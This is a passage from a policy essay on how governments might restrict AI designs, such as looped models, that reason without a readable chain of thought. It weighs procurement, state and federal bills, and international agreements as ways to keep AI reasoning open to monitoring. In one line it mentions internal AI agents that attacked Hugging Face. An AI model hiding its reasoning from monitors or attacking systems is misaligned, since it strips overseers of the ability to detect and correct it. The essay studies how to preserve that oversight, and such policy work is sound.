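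The same brief contains the closest thing to an industry norm on architecture. It says developers should, "all else equal", prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, until other methods give similar insight. But all else is rarely equal, because a company considering a looped model usually expects it to be cheaper or better. The brief also says other considerations may override its recommendations.

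Davies and Bearman concede that reporting doesn't guarantee anything, as the release of Astra showed. Still, a regulator needs agreed measurements before it can set a limit. The Montreal Protocol's cuts would have meant little if countries hadn't reported how much they produced.

### Buying only readable models

A government could refuse to buy models that do too much hidden reasoning. Its contracts could require a verified figure for opaque serial depth and access to the chain of thought after an incident. Purchasing rules already cover how models behave. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

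Private customers could do the same, as electronics companies did when they told suppliers to stop using CFC solvents. A bank might do so if it had to explain to its regulator why an AI agent moved a customer's money.

However, procurement has a serious gap because it covers only the models a company sells, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal. Agencies may also want the most capable model available, especially for defence. An agency that accepts a weaker model takes on all of the lost capability itself but shares the benefit of safer AI with everyone. Purchasing rules would therefore work best where readable models are nearly as good as the alternatives.

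### Laws that could carry a rule

The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that better capabilities can't come at that price. No existing law sets a limit on hidden reasoning, but several laws and proposals could carry one:

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it could do for readability |
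|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, but voluntary | Makes developers report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | California's is in force, and the other two start in January 2027 | Could make developers explain their choice of architecture in their safety frameworks |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not law | Would let the federal government block unsafe models |
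| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Would set safety standards and put government testers inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Would require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Would set up evaluations, without binding federal standards |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026, and voluntary | Could have outside auditors look at architecture |

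The European route is the most advanced. Researchers had asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and Constantin reports that the code turns this request into a filing with a named recipient. The AI Act, the law behind the code, gives the European Commission the power, scheduled to begin in August 2026, to fine developers of the most capable models. But the duty to report falling monitorability doesn't require developers to prevent the decline.

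The state laws have similar limits. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will too. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence a company must keep. Requiring companies to keep readable records of what a model was doing would be a modest addition and would make hidden reasoning less convenient.

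Penalties would also have to rise. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If giving up looping added 10% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, a company that broke a rule against looping would save $100 million.

Proposals in Congress have quickly become tougher. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also have given AI companies a legal duty of care and overridden state AI laws. The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

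SAFE would be the best fit for a rule on architecture. It would require models to meet government safety standards, which could include one for monitorability, before a company used them, even internally. It would also allow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". A regulator might try to stretch that phrase to cover architecture, but a court could easily read it to mean only things like computing power. Given the asbestos ruling, if Congress wants the regulator to control designs, it would be wise to say so explicitly and to specify whether the regulator must try monitoring first.

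Time is a problem for SAFE. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. The bill will also lapse with the current Congress if it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027. Democrats will then take control, but President Trump could still veto a new version.

The administration prefers voluntary arrangements. Reuters reports that, under the Accord, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could mention architecture.

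The White House already influences which models companies release, but Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* says it had no specific legal authority when it intervened over Anthropic's Mythos. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that its framework was still unpublished in October. Officials could use such a system to discourage hidden reasoning immediately, but a later administration could drop the policy just as quickly.

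### Agreements between companies and countries

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue that the more a rule costs developers, the more coordination it needs. Everyone might be better off if developers kept readable designs, but a company that does so alone could lose to a cheaper rival. A voluntary agreement may be enough if the added cost of a readable design, called the monitorability tax, is small. If it is large, holding companies to readable designs will take a law, and may also take a treaty between countries.

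Current estimates don't settle which of these applies. If looping saves only 7 to 18% of training costs, companies might well agree to do without it. If it saves half or more, a voluntary agreement would probably collapse. In either case, Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments prepare ways to verify compliance and that researchers look for ways to monitor the next generation of architectures, in case the attempt to keep the present ones fails.

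The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, proposes a much more ambitious treaty in *Plan A*, under which the United States and China would jointly regulate advanced AI and let each other see all their AI research. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that anyone could inspect any architecture or repeat any experiment, and the two sides could agree to ban designs they found alarming. This would solve the problem of secrecy, but it would require companies and armies to give up some of their most valuable secrets, and neither country has shown any sign of accepting that.

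In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Without competitors, it could favour safer architectures even if they were slower or more expensive. But the plan depends on a worldwide moratorium for everyone else, and the proposal didn't address whether that was politically feasible. If MAGIC chose the wrong architecture, there would also be no competitor to demonstrate a better one.

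In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill on the day OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the draft would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to define "advanced" AI and issue permits for work on it. The department would have full access to companies' data centres, and the worst offenders could get 20 years in prison.

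A permit system like this could easily include conditions on architecture, but the ban itself would be harder to apply. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. A rule about loops would at least avoid that difficulty, because an engineer can tell whether a model has them.

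Winter and Bullock (2026) are more cautious. In *Radical Optionality*, they suggest that governments avoid overregulation for now while building their capacity to act. For architecture, that might mean training inspectors and agreeing on measurements before regulating. This is sensible if hidden reasoning spreads slowly, but if it spreads quickly, the systems that use it could be expensive to change by the time governments are ready to act.

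### How AI measures up to the checklist

Applied to a rule against long hidden reasoning, the seven conditions from the earlier phase-outs give a mixed result:

| Condition | Position for AI | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors would agree on what the rule covers | Yes for a ban on loops, but a depth limit needs an agreed number and method | Partly |
| A few organisations control something the product needs | A few companies supply advanced chips, but a chip can run any architecture | Partly |
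| A substitute does the same job | Ordinary transformers come close, and most estimates of the extra cost are modest | Mostly, for now |
| A major company would gain | A developer without looped models might, but companies keep their designs secret | Unknown |
| Experts agree on the harm and how to measure it | They agree that hidden reasoning weakens monitoring, but not on how much is dangerous | Partly |
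| The rule gives outsiders a reason to join | Access to chips could, but the United States already restricts China's | Weakly |
| The law says how much risk justifies action | No law does this for architecture | No |

Chips are the nearest equivalent to the American ports that turned away single-hull tankers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. A government could let suppliers sell large numbers of chips only to companies that accept inspections of their models, though the inspectors would still need to see the code.

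Chips are also easier to divert than ships. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, Huang said he hadn't known about the diversion.

Open-weight models are easier to inspect than secret ones but harder to withdraw. Anyone can download ByteDance's Ouro and see that it has loops, but nobody can recall the copies. A ban could stop companies from publishing larger looped models, but it wouldn't remove those already in circulation. This matters less while the published models are small, but it would become a bigger problem if a company released one close to Astra.

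The rivalry with China is probably the hardest obstacle. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits worked because a country could escape them by joining. The United States restricts chip exports to China to slow its AI development, so China would gain no chips by adopting a rule on architecture unless Washington relaxed those controls. American companies can also argue that a rule at home would hand the lead to Chinese developers. The strength of that argument again depends on the size of the monitorability tax. A country that gives up a 10% saving in training costs loses little of its lead, especially if it has far more chips.

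Companies replace their leading AI models within months, whereas a tanker lasts about 25 years, so a rule for new models could change what most people use quite quickly. But the software, know-how and confidence that a company builds up around a design last longer than any one model. If one generation of looped models succeeds, the next team will start from that design because it works, as nuclear engineers did with the light-water reactor.

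### Neutral rules and frozen designs

The Trump administration objects to writing new rules for each new technology. The G20 Carolina Principles, which all the group's members endorsed in September 2026, advise against creating regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". On this view, the law should punish hacking or fraud whether or not an AI system used loops.

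That works well for harms that people can detect and trace, but badly if the design itself makes misbehaviour harder to detect, because a court can't punish an attack that nobody noticed. A better version of the objection is that many uses of AI don't need readable reasoning. If a laboratory can check the protein shape a model proposes, it hardly matters how the model found it. A rule could therefore apply only to general-purpose models above a certain capability level, or to agents that act without someone checking each step.

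A more serious worry is that a law would lock in a poor design. Ordinary transformers are not especially safe, and they may become less readable as they improve. If researchers found a looped model whose internals were easier to understand, a categorical ban would keep it off the market. Companies would also have less reason to look for one, just as shipyards had little reason to build the mid-deck tanker.

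The Frontier Model Forum's brief hints at a solution, since it prefers written reasoning only until other methods offer similar insight. A law could include the same kind of exit condition, which the American double-hull rule lacked, and have a panel of experts review it every year. The panel would need access to the companies' own results, and most of its members shouldn't work for companies whose models depend on its decision. It could approve a new design for limited use first and widen the approval as evidence came in.
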